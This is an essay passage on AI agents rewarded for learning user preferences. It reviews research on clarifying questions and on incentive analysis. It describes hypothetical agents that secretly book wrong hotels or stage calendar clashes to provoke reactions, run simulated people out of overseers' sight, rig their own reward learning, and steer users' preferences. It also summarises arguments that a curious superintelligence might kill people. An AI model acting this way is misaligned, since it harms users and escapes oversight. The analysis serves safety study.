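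These accounts of how an unplanned bonus could arise remain inferences. Wan and colleagues demonstrated that deliberately rewarding inquiry can change how a language model treats its user, and the trip-planning example shows that a small confusion between value and reward could have a large effect. Neither establishes that ordinary training on human ratings has produced an assistant that values questions for their own sake. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that such training discourages questions because it rewards a single complete reply. The results from the AI judge in the experiment by Deng and colleagues are only weak evidence for either side. The clarifier trained on the judge's ratings asked more than twice as many questions as the one trained on information gain, but fewer than the clarifier had asked before any training.

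## What frequent questions cost the person who answers

In the ticket example, each question had a *query cost* of 1. This measures the user's time, attention and annoyance in answering, in the same units as the value of the ticket. If the reward leaves it out, the agent's score doesn't fall when the user loses patience.

The time spent answering questions is the easiest burden to estimate. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code, its programming assistant, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If it asked one needless question an hour, and each took two minutes to answer, the average user would spend 40 minutes a week answering them.

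The burden of a question depends more on when it arrives than on how long it takes to answer. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that work through long tasks with little supervision, points out that a question makes the person switch away from other work and holds up the agent until she replies, and that too many questions erode her trust. If she is in a three-hour meeting, a question that takes five seconds to answer can delay the task until the meeting ends. The same question would have caused almost no disruption or delay while she was still typing her request.

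Answering some questions also means giving up privacy. An assistant choosing an airline seat might ask the user whether she is pregnant. She can answer in one word, but she may not want the assistant or the company behind it to know, and she can't take the answer back. Even declining to answer may reveal something. An information bonus makes such questions more likely because it is largest for facts the agent can't guess, and the facts people keep private are often hard to guess.

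Researchers who include a query cost often choose the number themselves. Dong and colleagues, for instance, set it at 0.01 per question in one experiment. A chosen value is enough to compare rules for asking, but it doesn't show how much a question burdens the person who answers it.

### When patience runs out

Frequent questions can also make the answers worse. As an invented example, suppose the user has a 10% chance of answering the first question wrongly, and each answer raises her error rate by two percentage points, until she answers the twenty-first at random. If these are yes/no questions, the first can yield at most 0.53 bit and the eleventh at most 0.12 bit. However many questions the assistant asks, it can learn at most about 3.6 bits from her, and 2.1 of those come from the first five.

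The order of the questions therefore matters. If the assistant asks about the ticket first, the answer improves its decision by 2 on average, as before. If it first asks ten questions about tea and other trivia, they use up her attention, and her error rate has reached 30% by the time it asks about the ticket. There is then a 21% chance that she says "flight" and means it, and a 21% chance that she says it by mistake. Switching to the plane ticket is as likely to lose 10 as to gain 10, so her answer no longer improves the decision.

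When a user is tired, her answers can also lead to more questions. Take an assistant that must be 95% sure of a preference before it acts, starts at 50–50, and knows how often the user makes mistakes. It needs an average of 2.4 questions if 10% of her answers are wrong, 9.3 if 30% are wrong, and 37 if 40% are wrong. Her mistakes make her look undecided, so the assistant asks again, which tires her further and leads to more mistakes. Once she is answering at random, no number of questions will be enough.

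An assistant that doesn't notice her fatigue asks fewer questions but makes more mistakes. If it still assumes a 10% error rate, it stops asking once one answer has come up two more times than the other. With a real error rate of 40%, this takes 3.8 questions on average. The assistant is then almost 99% sure of her preference, but it is wrong 31% of the time.

Whether an agent gets caught in this loop depends on why it asks questions. A reward for surprise makes the loop worse. A reward for information gain weakens it if the agent recognizes that she is tired, but if the agent thinks her contradictions mean her tastes are changing, it has a reason to ask again. An agent that asks only to improve its decision would stop once her answers were too unreliable to affect what it did, but it also needs a realistic estimate of her errors.

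The loop is supported by argument rather than experiment, and its strength depends on how quickly real people become careless. A user may also stop replying, which ends the loop but leaves the assistant without the answers it needed.

### Teaching a robot that asks questions

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) tested how people react to a robot that constantly asks questions. Twenty-four people taught simple concepts to Simon, a humanoid robot. They placed one coloured paper shape above another and told Simon whether the pair was an example of the concept. A "house" was any pair with a pink triangle on top and a square below. Simon could ask for a particular example by requesting a different top or bottom piece.

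Each person taught the robot, Simon, in four ways. In one, Simon never asked anything. In another, it made a request after every example the person labelled. In a third, it asked only when the person's last example had taught it nothing or when few informative examples were left. In the fourth, it asked only when the person said, "Simon, do you have any questions?" People could ignore any request.

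Only six of the 24 people taught the silent robot its concept exactly. The three robots that asked questions learned significantly more accurately and from fewer examples, but the one that asked constantly didn't learn significantly better than the two that asked less.

People rated the robot that asked questions constantly the easiest to teach, and one said that teaching it was "really easy because I didn't have to think". But some felt bombarded by its questions or less involved in the teaching. People also rated all three questioning robots more enjoyable than the silent one, although the difference was significant only for the robot that waited for permission. When asked to choose between the two more restrained questioners, two thirds preferred the one that waited for permission, mostly because it left them in control.

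The questions didn't save people significant time. People teaching a questioning robot tended to underestimate how much it had learned, so they kept teaching after it had finished learning. A robot that keeps asking may seem to have more left to learn than it does. Cakmak and colleagues recommend that robots show more clearly what they have learned and when the teacher can stop.

Some of the robot's questions taught it nothing. Simon could ask for only one piece to be changed at a time, so it sometimes had to request an example it already understood to reach one it didn't. Several people noticed, and tested the robot on the example instead of labelling it. One was no longer sure that Simon was asking for the right examples. Cakmak and colleagues suggest that such questions may have made people less willing to answer the useful ones. If so, needless questions can also reduce how much the agent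 learns, which gives it a reason to avoid them even if its reward leaves out the user's effort.

*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) reports the same experiment more harshly, saying that people found the constant questions annoying and that some said they had "turned their brain off" or lost track of what they were teaching. It cites similar findings by Guillory and Bilmes (2011) for a film recommendation system, and concludes that designers can't expect users to label examples indefinitely. The original ratings only partly support this account. People disliked losing control, but they preferred a robot that asked too much to one that never asked, and they judged the questioning robots' progress more accurately than the silent robot's.

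The comparison with the silent robot is less certain than the one among the three questioners. Everyone taught the silent robot first, so practice may have improved the later sessions. Each kind of questioning also went with a different concept, and people's ratings of difficulty depended partly on how intuitive they found the concept. More importantly, these people had come to teach a robot, and its questions helped them do that. Someone who wants a train ticket has less reason to enjoy being asked about it. The study didn't report whether people's answers became less accurate during a session, so it provides no direct evidence about the loop.

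### Long tasks with a detail missing

Agents built on language models can work for many steps without supervision, and an early wrong guess can ruin all the later work. Pu and colleagues tested whether such agents ask questions when they need to. They took tasks that agents could complete fully or in part, removed one or two details, and checked whether the agents noticed.

A language model first split each set of instructions into removable details about the goal, the constraints, the source of the inputs, or background knowledge. It then scored each detail for how badly a wrong guess would damage the result and how easily an agent could work the detail out. The details that were most important and hardest to guess were the best candidates for removal. For example, an agent might have to create a payroll spreadsheet from attendance records and salary rates without being told to calculate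 each employee's total earnings.

Pu and colleagues then had agents attempt the shortened tasks several times, instead of relying on the scores. They labelled the missing detail *outcome-critical* if the agents always failed, *divergent* if they sometimes succeeded, and *benign* if they reliably worked it out. A separate check removed cases where the shortened instructions described a different but complete task. This left 285 tasks: 100 using a range of software tools, 85 set in a simulated office, and 100 repairing real code.

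The agents could put questions to a simulated user, a language model that had the original instructions. Another language model judged the questions. It counted an agent as over-clarifying for any of three reasons:

- *Redundant* questions repeated an earlier question or asked for something the user had already provided.
- *Unnecessary* questions asked about information that was still in the instructions.
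- *Disproportionate* questioning meant asking at least three questions for little improvement in the result.

Under-clarifying included starting work before asking about something critical, asking too few questions for the amount of missing information, and treating a guess as fact. The table gives the results for five leading models of the time. The last two columns cover only trials in which the agent asked at least one question, and the same trial can count in both.

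| Model | Asked in tool tasks | Asked in office tasks | Asked in code tasks | Over-clarified | Under-clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% | 8% | 31% |

GPT-5.2 was the only model that over-clarified more often than it under-clarified. The other four more often asked too little than too much, and the table understates this because its last two columns leave out any model that guesses without asking anything. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on any code task, but those columns don't reflect that.

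On the tool tasks, the five models' average success rate fell from 96% with full instructions to 44% with details missing, and rose to 73% when the models could ask questions. (A model succeeded at a task if at least one of its three attempts did.) On the code tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask, and from 0% to 71% on those whose missing detail was outcome-critical, so even a user who found its questions tiresome would have been better off answering them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and stayed at 79% on the code tasks.

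The results for GPT-5.2 are less favourable on the tool tasks. Based on the published averages, it asked about 500 questions in 300 attempts and raised its success rate by 32 points, while Claude Opus 4.5 asked about 240 questions and raised its rate by 31 points. GPT-5.2 asked questions in at least 81% of attempts on every kind of task, even though its questions helped much more on some kinds than on others.

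Pu and colleagues measure efficiency by the average improvement per question, and GPT-5.2 did worst on this measure in the tool tasks. But an agent can have a low average without asking too much. Suppose one question improves the result by 20 points, a second improves it by 5, and the effort of answering each is equivalent to losing 1 point. The agent should ask both, even though this lowers its average from 20 points per question to 12.5. An agent that tried to maximize the average would ask only its best question and guess the answers to the others.

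In another experiment, Pu and colleagues came closer to measuring what additional questions are worth. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user and measured how much of each task it completed. When they told it that the user was a busy executive who should rarely be disturbed, it asked 124 questions over 300 attempts, and its progress improved by 16.7 points. With no description, it asked 186 and improved by 23.3. When told that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer, it asked 266 and improved by 25.6. Going from 124 to 186 questions added 6.6 points, but the next 80 questions added only 2.3. Whether those 80 were worth asking depends on how much they would burden the user, which the experiment didn't measure.

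The conditions probably encouraged questions. Pu and colleagues told the agents that critical information might be missing, that they should ask for any missing details, and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. An agent with ordinary instructions might ask fewer questions. The simulated user never got tired or annoyed and never left, so the agents faced no consequences for asking too much. The judge was also a language model, and it may label different questions as unnecessary than a user would.

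### Coding agents at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions in which people worked with Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This is roughly what one would expect if it asked when unsure, but Anthropic cautions that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

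Many of the agent's stops had little to do with vague instructions. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), obtain passwords or other access (12%), and get approval before acting (11%). Counting every stop as a question about preferences would therefore overstate how often the agent asks what people want.

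The reasons people gave for interrupting are evidence both for and against asking more questions. In 32% of cases, the person wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which the agent might have obtained by asking. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude sorted these reasons, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

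Experienced users also gave up some routine checks. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before every action. New users turned this off completely in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used the tool 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Growing trust may explain the change better than annoyance, but most of Simon's teachers likewise preferred to decide when the robot could ask. Anthropic argues against rules that would require approval for every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

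Developers' published guidance favours asking, but with limits. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks and encourages other developers to do the same. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

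OpenAI has changed the wording of its guidance on clarifying questions. The first version of the Model Spec included "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. A later version has "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to his *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

Stating an assumption can burden the user much less than asking a question. The ticket assistant could write, "I'll book the train unless you'd rather fly." Suppose reading this reduces the value she gets by 0.1 and replying reduces it by 1. She replies only in the 30% of cases where she wants to fly, so the average reduction is 0.4. She still gets the right ticket, for a net value of 9.6 instead of the 9 she gets when the assistant asks. This works only if she reads the message before the booking becomes final.

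### Why an agent asks too much

An agent can ask unnecessary questions without valuing inquiry for its own sake. It may misjudge what it already knows, or fail to notice that the answer is in its instructions. It may be cautious because its training penalized wrong guesses but didn't account for the user's time.

Pu and colleagues' results fit these explanations at least as well as they fit terminal inquiry. In a separate set of runs on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 74% of attempts when the missing detail was outcome-critical and in 58% when it was benign. When the researchers prompted it to plan explicitly before acting, it asked in 77% of the outcome-critical attempts and 88% of the benign ones. There were only 15 benign tasks, so the reversal may be due to chance. But changing the prompt can evidently change how often a model asks, even when its training stays the same,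 and planning may just bring up more things that could go wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved more like an agent that treats questions as a means to an end. It asked an average of 0.99 times per attempt when the missing detail was outcome-critical and the user was waiting to help, but only 0.22 times when the detail was benign and the user was busy. This suggests that any information bonus had less influence than the needs of the task and the user. It doesn't rule out a small bonus, since an agent with one would also ask less as questions became more burdensome.

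A better test would make it obvious to the agent that an answer can't affect anything it does. A researcher could tell it that the only available ticket is already booked and can't be changed, then let it continue the conversation. An agent that had only misjudged its uncertainty would have no reason to ask whether the user would have preferred to fly. If it asked anyway, the researcher would still have to rule out politeness, habit and preparation for a later trip. An agent that gave up part of its task reward for the answer would be stronger evidence that it values learning preferences for its own sake.

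The remedy depends on why an agent asks too many questions. If it misjudges what it knows, better estimates of its own uncertainty would help. They wouldn't help if the agent has an information bonus, because it could use them to find more things it doesn't know about the user.

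## Provoking people in order to learn from their reactions

An assistant that has learned all it can from a user's ordinary life can still have much to learn about her, because her past choices only show how she behaves in situations she has already faced. To find out how she would behave in others, the assistant can ask her to imagine them or create them itself.

Suppose an assistant's user has always booked the cheapest hotel. She may be careful with money, or her employer may reimburse only the lowest price. Both explanations predict that she will book the cheapest hotel next time, so watching her do it doesn't help the assistant tell which is right. If the assistant told her that her employer had dropped the limit, the explanations would predict different bookings. If the assistant thought them equally likely, her choice would give it 1 bit of information.

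An agent rewarded for learning a person's preferences, if it can choose the situation she faces, looks for the one with the largest information gain. Once its remaining hypotheses make the same predictions about her everyday life, it can learn more only from unusual situations. The reward then pushes the agent towards situations in which nobody has seen her before.

An agent that values learning only as a means to better decisions can also have reason to experiment. It might offer the user a slightly more expensive hotel to see whether she takes it, if the result would improve many later bookings. As in the ticket example, the agent runs a test when the improvement in later decisions plus the bonus exceeds the cost c, which now includes any harm the test does. With no bonus, it runs a test only when the improvement alone exceeds c.

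### From strange questions to simulated people

Hypothetical questions do the least harm, even when they are odd. If the assistant asks a traveler whether she would rather share a room with a stranger or sleep at the airport, she knows it is only a question and can decline to answer. But people don't always know what they would do in a situation they have never faced, so the assistant may learn little from her answer.

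An assistant might study a user's real behaviour by testing her without telling her, for example by deliberately booking the wrong hotel or putting mistakes in a letter to see which ones she corrects. She loses time or money without having agreed to the test. Telling her would often spoil the result, since she might then behave as she thinks she should. An information bonus therefore favours secrecy, although the reward formula doesn't mention secrecy.

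A staged dilemma can hurt her more, because she has to give up something she values. Suppose the assistant manages her calendar and could make a friend's birthday dinner clash with a work deadline. It thinks she is equally likely to put her friend or her job first. The clash would leave her 5 units worse off, and her choice would reveal which she puts first, which is 1 bit of information. Asking her to imagine the clash would leave her only 1 unit worse off, but if she would misjudge her own choice 30% of the time, her answer would carry only 0.12 bits. If neither her choice nor her answer would improve any decision, an agent gains by staging the clash once its bonus for learning exceeds 5 units per bit. Asking isn't worthwhile until the bonus passes 8.4 units per bit, and by then staging the clash gains more, so this agent would never try asking first.

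The threshold also depends on what the designer penalized. If the reward includes only a penalty of 1 for the time she spends rearranging her week, any bonus above 1 is enough, so the bonus of 1.5 that led the ticket assistant to ask eleven questions would also lead it to stage the clash.

An agent could experiment on a simulated copy of the user instead of the user herself. The Alignment Forum's entry on *mind crime*, a term it credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that simulates people in enough detail for them to be conscious, makes them suffer through whatever scenarios it is testing, and then discards them. *On mindcrime* (Thomas, 2017) summarizes Bostrom's worry similarly and adds that a machine could do such harm far faster than people could. This could all happen inside the AI's own computer, so an overseer who watched only its outward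 actions would see nothing wrong.

This could happen without any intention to experiment on anyone. Arbital's *Mindcrime* points out that the best predictive model of a person might be detailed enough to be a person itself. A LessWrong entry traces the danger to the instrumental pressure to predict people accurately, which exists even without an information bonus. A bonus adds to that pressure and gives the agent a reason to keep running scenarios after the predictions have stopped being useful. If the reward counts only the living user's time, c is zero for everything that happens to a simulated copy of the user.

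A simulation built from what the agent already knows would teach an ideal Bayesian agent nothing, because such an agent has already worked out every consequence of its knowledge. A real agent hasn't, so running the simulation could change its belief and earn the bonus. A copy made from a scan of the user's brain would give either agent new evidence. Nobody can build such a copy, and nobody knows whether it would have experiences, which makes simulation the most speculative of the four cases and potentially the worst.

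### Watching a reaction and causing it

An agent may want to see how a user reacts to losing a reservation but have no reason to cause the loss. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) separates these two motives with *causal influence diagrams*. Each diagram has one node for the agent's decision, at least one for its utility, and others for everything else that matters. An arrow into the decision shows what the agent can see when it decides, and the other arrows show causes and effects.

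A variable has *value of information* if the agent could do better by seeing it before deciding, and *value of control* if the agent could do better by setting it. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable when its decision can change its utility by changing that variable. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility.

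In one example, a system chooses posts for a user and earns reward when she clicks. It would benefit from setting her original opinions, but it has no way to change them. Its posts can change her later opinions, which affect her clicks, so the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on those later opinions.

The earlier paper *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains why an agent might want control, using the example of a system that recommends how much someone should eat based on her fitness tracker's step count. The system would gain if she exercised more, because she would be fitter. It would also gain from an upgrade to the tracker's firmware, because an accurate step count would lead to better recommendations. The paper calls the first an incentive for direct control and the second an incentive for information.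 In the diagram, the firmware affects her fitness only through the system's recommendation.

The same distinction applies to an assistant that could stage a situation before it books a hotel:

situation → reaction → booking → value to the user.

Her preferences also affect both her reaction and the value of the booking. Staging the situation is like upgrading the firmware, since it helps only through a better booking. Once the booking is final, the arrow from reaction to booking disappears, and so does any reason to stage the situation. An information bonus adds another chain:

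situation → reaction → belief → bonus.

This chain contains no decision, so the agent has an incentive for direct control under the earlier paper's definition. The agent now benefits from provoking a reaction, just as the fitness system benefited from extra exercise, even after the booking is final.

A designer might try to give the bonus only for reactions that the assistant did nothing to cause. If a hotel loses the reservation by mistake, the assistant could earn the bonus by learning from the user's complaint. But the designer would have to decide what counts as causing a reaction. An assistant that neglected to confirm the reservation might still get the bonus for learning from the user's reaction to the mix-up that followed.

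Everitt and colleagues discuss a stricter separation that Stuart Armstrong proposed for question-answering systems. A coin toss decides whether people read the system's answer, and the system is rewarded for being right only when they don't. It therefore never has both a reason and a means to influence events. A comparable rule for an assistant would give the information bonus only during randomly chosen periods in which the assistant watched the user without acting. The assistant would lose whatever it could have learned from well-chosen questions, and the bonus would have to exclude anything it had set in motion beforehand.

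The diagrams can't show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. An ordinary assistant with a booking still to make and an assistant with a bonus both have a chain running from the user's reaction to their reward. They differ in how much harm they would accept for the information, which depends on numbers that the diagram leaves out.

### When an agent can choose what it learns

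Changing the user's situation is less of a problem for learning if her answer was already settled. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study the case where it wasn't. Their agents learn what to maximize while already maximizing it, so an agent can gain by influencing what it learns.

The main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as final. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 if "banker" is the right answer, and becoming a doctor brings a reward of 1 if "doctor" is the right answer. The child's situation depends on what the parents would say.

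| What the child knows about the parents | Type of learning | What asking does |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks the answer by picking the parent |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are the same for both parents, but the answers may differ |
| They agree, and are equally likely to say either | Uninfluenceable | The child discovers an answer that was already settled |

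Learning is *riggable* if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with, and *unriggable* otherwise. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's actions can reveal but not alter. Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, but unriggable learning can still be influenceable. This happens in the second row, where no fact determines the right answer when the parents disagree.

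Unriggable learning can still lead to very bad outcomes. In another of their examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides which side it plays. Normally it is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the learning is unriggable. The agent swaps them anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

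Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on the career example in a small grid, treating the mother's answer as correct. The money and the stethoscope were each one step from the start, in different directions. The father was one step away and the mother two, and each move reduced the reward by 0.1. Because the learning rule counted only answers the agent had heard, an agent that knew the mother would say "banker" still walked to her and back before taking the money, for a reward of 9.5 instead of 9.9. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and took the money. Under the learning rule it was still undecided, so it credited itself with half of the banker's reward, for a total of 4.9, although its true reward was −0.1.

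In the unriggable version, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but earned an average of 2.45 by the mother's standard. An agent designed to learn only what the mother would have said asked her and earned 5.0. These were tiny worlds with scripted parents, so the results confirm the theory but don't show how often a deployed system would behave this way.

An information bonus would have made the pointless walk to the mother more attractive, because her answer moved the agent's official estimate from 50–50 to certainty. That counts as one bit of learning, even though the agent already knew what she would say.

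### Paying too much for an honest answer

Armstrong and colleagues suggest making learning uninfluenceable by defining the goal by what would have happened without the agent's interference. In their example, an agent told to maximize whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. If the instruction instead refers to what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent learns nothing about its goal by forging a message.

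This prevents the agent from steering what it learns, but it doesn't limit how much the agent will give up to learn it. Suppose the penalty for each move rises from 0.1 to 1 in the example of the child whose parents always agree. Going straight for the money takes one move and earns an average of 5 − 1 = 4, while asking the father first takes three moves and earns 5.5 − 3 = 2.5. The child goes straight for the money if it gets no bonus for learning, but asks its father first if the bonus is above 1.5 per bit. The father's answer is honest and the child can't change it, but asking adds 2 in penalties and raises the average reward before penalties by only 0.5.

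The same is true of the birthday dinner. If the user would always have put her friend first, staging the clash reveals a fact about her that the assistant could not alter. The learning is uninfluenceable, but she still loses 5. An accurate, secret and painful experiment can fully satisfy the condition, because the condition restricts only how the agent's conclusions depend on its actions, not how much harm those actions do or who suffers it.

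Uninfluenceable learning also has a drawback. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who wants to be able to correct the process later may therefore have to give the agent some opportunity to steer it.

### Preferences that form in the asking

Uninfluenceable learning also requires something definite to learn. *The Construction of Preference*, an article by the psychologist Paul Slovic, reviews evidence that people's preferences are often "constructed—not merely revealed" when someone asks about them. Their apparent preferences change with how the options are described and what form the answer takes. Lichtenstein and Slovic, who edited a book also called *The Construction of Preference*, describe preference reversals, in which someone may choose one option over another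 but put a higher price on the one she rejected.

Suppose a hotel guest chooses a quiet room over a large one but says she would pay more for the large one. An assistant that knows this can get either answer by choosing how to ask, just as the child could by choosing which parent to ask. If the assistant earns more commission on large rooms, it has a reason to ask what she would pay. Defining her preference as what she would have said without the assistant doesn't help much, because that also depends on how someone would have asked her.

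Questions may also affect what people do later, which psychologists call the *question-behaviour effect*. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, describe a study in which researchers asked students whether they intended to exercise. Two months later, 26% reported exercising, compared with 14% of students who hadn't answered the question. Across 116 tests, Wood and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 59th percentile of people who weren't asked.

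Later evidence points to a smaller effect. In *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) combined 43 randomized trials with more than 104,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average person only from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. They also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. In the six preregistered trials, the estimate was −0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), commenting on the review by Wood and colleagues and one other, had already concluded that the case for using the effect in public health was limited.

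Questions can have other effects on the people who answer them. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* cites randomized studies in which people who filled in questionnaires about the consequences of illness reported more anxiety than people who didn't. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* found that people who answered repeated questions about their mood became clearer about their feelings, but their mood became neither more nor less pleasant.

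On this evidence, an ordinary question usually changes behaviour very little, and a change in behaviour doesn't prove a change in preference. But the researchers in these trials asked everyone in a group similar questions, so the averages don't show what an agent could achieve if it tried many wordings on one person and kept those that produced the largest reactions. Such an agent might also push that person's preferences in a consistent direction over time.

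An information bonus rewards an agent for helping to create a preference just as it does for discovering one. In the earlier seat example, the indifferent user kept answering at random. A real person might instead say "aisle" on a whim, come to think of herself as someone who likes the aisle, and give the same answer from then on. The agent's uncertainty would fall as much as if she had always preferred the aisle.

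### Would a curious AI keep people because they are interesting?

Some people think curiosity about humanity would make an AI safer. In July 2023, Elon Musk said his new company, xAI, would try to build a "maximally curious" AI. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity", because humanity is much more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality directly, which raises the question of whose morality to use.

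Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) argues that an AI's curiosity about people would not necessarily protect them. He writes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit ...". A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might learn enough about flourishing people and move on. It might also find it more efficient to dissect a few thousand people and run simulations based on the results.

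Musk's argument depends on an AI's interest in people giving it a reason to leave them free and well. This is partly right, since an AI that interfered with everyone could no longer see how people live when left alone. But it would need to leave only some of them alone, and how many depends on what it is curious about. To estimate to within one percentage point what share of people prefer trains to planes, it would need a random sample of about 10,000. If it wanted to know the details of each person's life, every additional person would be worth including. It would still have no particular reason to make those lives good, and it might lose interest in anyone it had fully understood.

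Alexander's scenarios assume that nothing else in the AI's goals weighs against the harm. That is a fair reading of "maximally", although he allows that Musk's remarks may be only part of a larger plan, and he does not object to curiosity as one goal among several. An agent that also gives weight to avoiding harm to people will accept only a limited amount of harm for each bit of information. Some of Alexander's examples also depend on how the designer defines curiosity. He imagines an AI that replaces humans with random noise because noise is more complex. A reward for surprise could lead to this, but a reward for information gain would not if the AI recognized the noise as random.

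Alexander also objects that nobody could reliably build such an AI. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. An AI that explored jungles and distant moons during training might end up with the goal of knowing everything about every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to achieve if the solar system were empty. He would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop. This preference assumes the AI would still obey once it became powerful.

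Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares replied later in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence that put truth first would kill people, because keeping them happy, healthy and free would take resources that could produce more truths in other ways. The argument assumes an AI powerful enough to redirect those resources and a goal that nothing else outweighs. It requires less than Alexander's scenarios do, since the AI needn't want to experiment on anyone, only to find a better use for the resources people live on.

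Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that anyone can give an AI a precise desire such as truth-seeking. They cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after the company had instructed it not to avoid well-substantiated politically incorrect claims. The incident shows that an instruction can have unintended effects, but it is weaker evidence about a future system's goals, because an instruction in a prompt differs from a goal learned in training.

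*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that an AI can investigate the world without enjoying discovery. The AI can instead estimate the value of information, and can learn from experience that, for example, odd patches of ground are sometimes worth digging up. The piece argues that a superintelligence would most likely rely on such estimates rather than feel curious, though it allows that language models might acquire something like curiosity during training. It suggests that an AI that began with such a drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation.

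That last step doesn't follow for an agent that values learning as an end. In the same essay, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes and argue that it would refuse to become an AI that wants happiness, because there would then be fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued learning about people for its own sake would refuse to give up that value, because it would then learn less about them.

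## Seeking surprise or predictability, and the pressure on what people want

An agent rewarded for learning about people can gain by disturbing them, because it learns more when they do something it couldn't foresee. A designer might try to avoid this by rewarding the agent for correct predictions instead. Both rewards encourage the agent to study people. But once it knows someone well, its reward for learning increases if her preferences become less settled, whereas an agent rewarded for prediction benefits when they stop changing.

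### A preference that flips

*Preference drift* is change over time in what a person prefers, whether or not an agent caused it. In a simple case, a user wants either a hot lunch or a cold one, and each day her preference flips with probability e. An assistant asks her every day, and she always answers correctly.

Her answer removes all the assistant's uncertainty about that day. By the next day she may have changed her mind, so the entropy of its belief has risen again to

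H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

This is also how much the assistant will learn, on average, from her next answer. If her preference never changed, the assistant would learn one bit on the first day and nothing afterwards. If e is 5%, it learns 0.29 bit a day, or about 105 bits a year. If e is 20%, it learns 0.72 bit a day, or about 264 bits a year. An agent can learn only so much from a fixed list of facts, but here each day adds a new fact, so that limit no longer protects her.

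| Chance of a flip each day | Bits learned per day | Best possible rate of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 95% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 80% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

An agent with an information bonus gains if e moves towards 50%, where her choice of lunch is as unpredictable as a coin toss. An agent rewarded for good predictions gains if e moves towards zero. It would do equally well with someone who alternated every day, but keeping a person's preference fixed is probably easier. Neither reward depends on whether she enjoys her lunch, so the reward for prediction would be just as high if she settled on a meal that bored her.

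Making her preference less stable also leads the assistant to ask more questions. Suppose it earns 1.5 per bit, loses 1 for each question, and can choose when to ask. Its uncertainty grows between questions, and after n days the chance that her preference differs from her last answer is (1 − (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2. Not counting the value of ordering the right lunch, its net reward is highest if it asks every nine days when e is 5%, earning 0.04 a day. When e is 20%, it does best by asking every other day, earning 0.18 a day.

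These results depend on the bonus rewarding knowledge of what she wants *today*. A designer could instead reward only lasting knowledge, such as the value of e. The assistant would then estimate e from her answers, treat each flip as noise, and gradually run out of things to learn. It would still gain a little from changing e, because it could then learn the new value.

### Influence and a long enough horizon

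Each agent can act on its incentive only if its actions can change e. An assistant could raise e by describing a tempting alternative every morning, or lower it by opening with "Your usual?" Both are milder than staging a dilemma, and a good assistant might do either for good reasons. An agent in training could therefore pick up such habits without planning to manipulate her.

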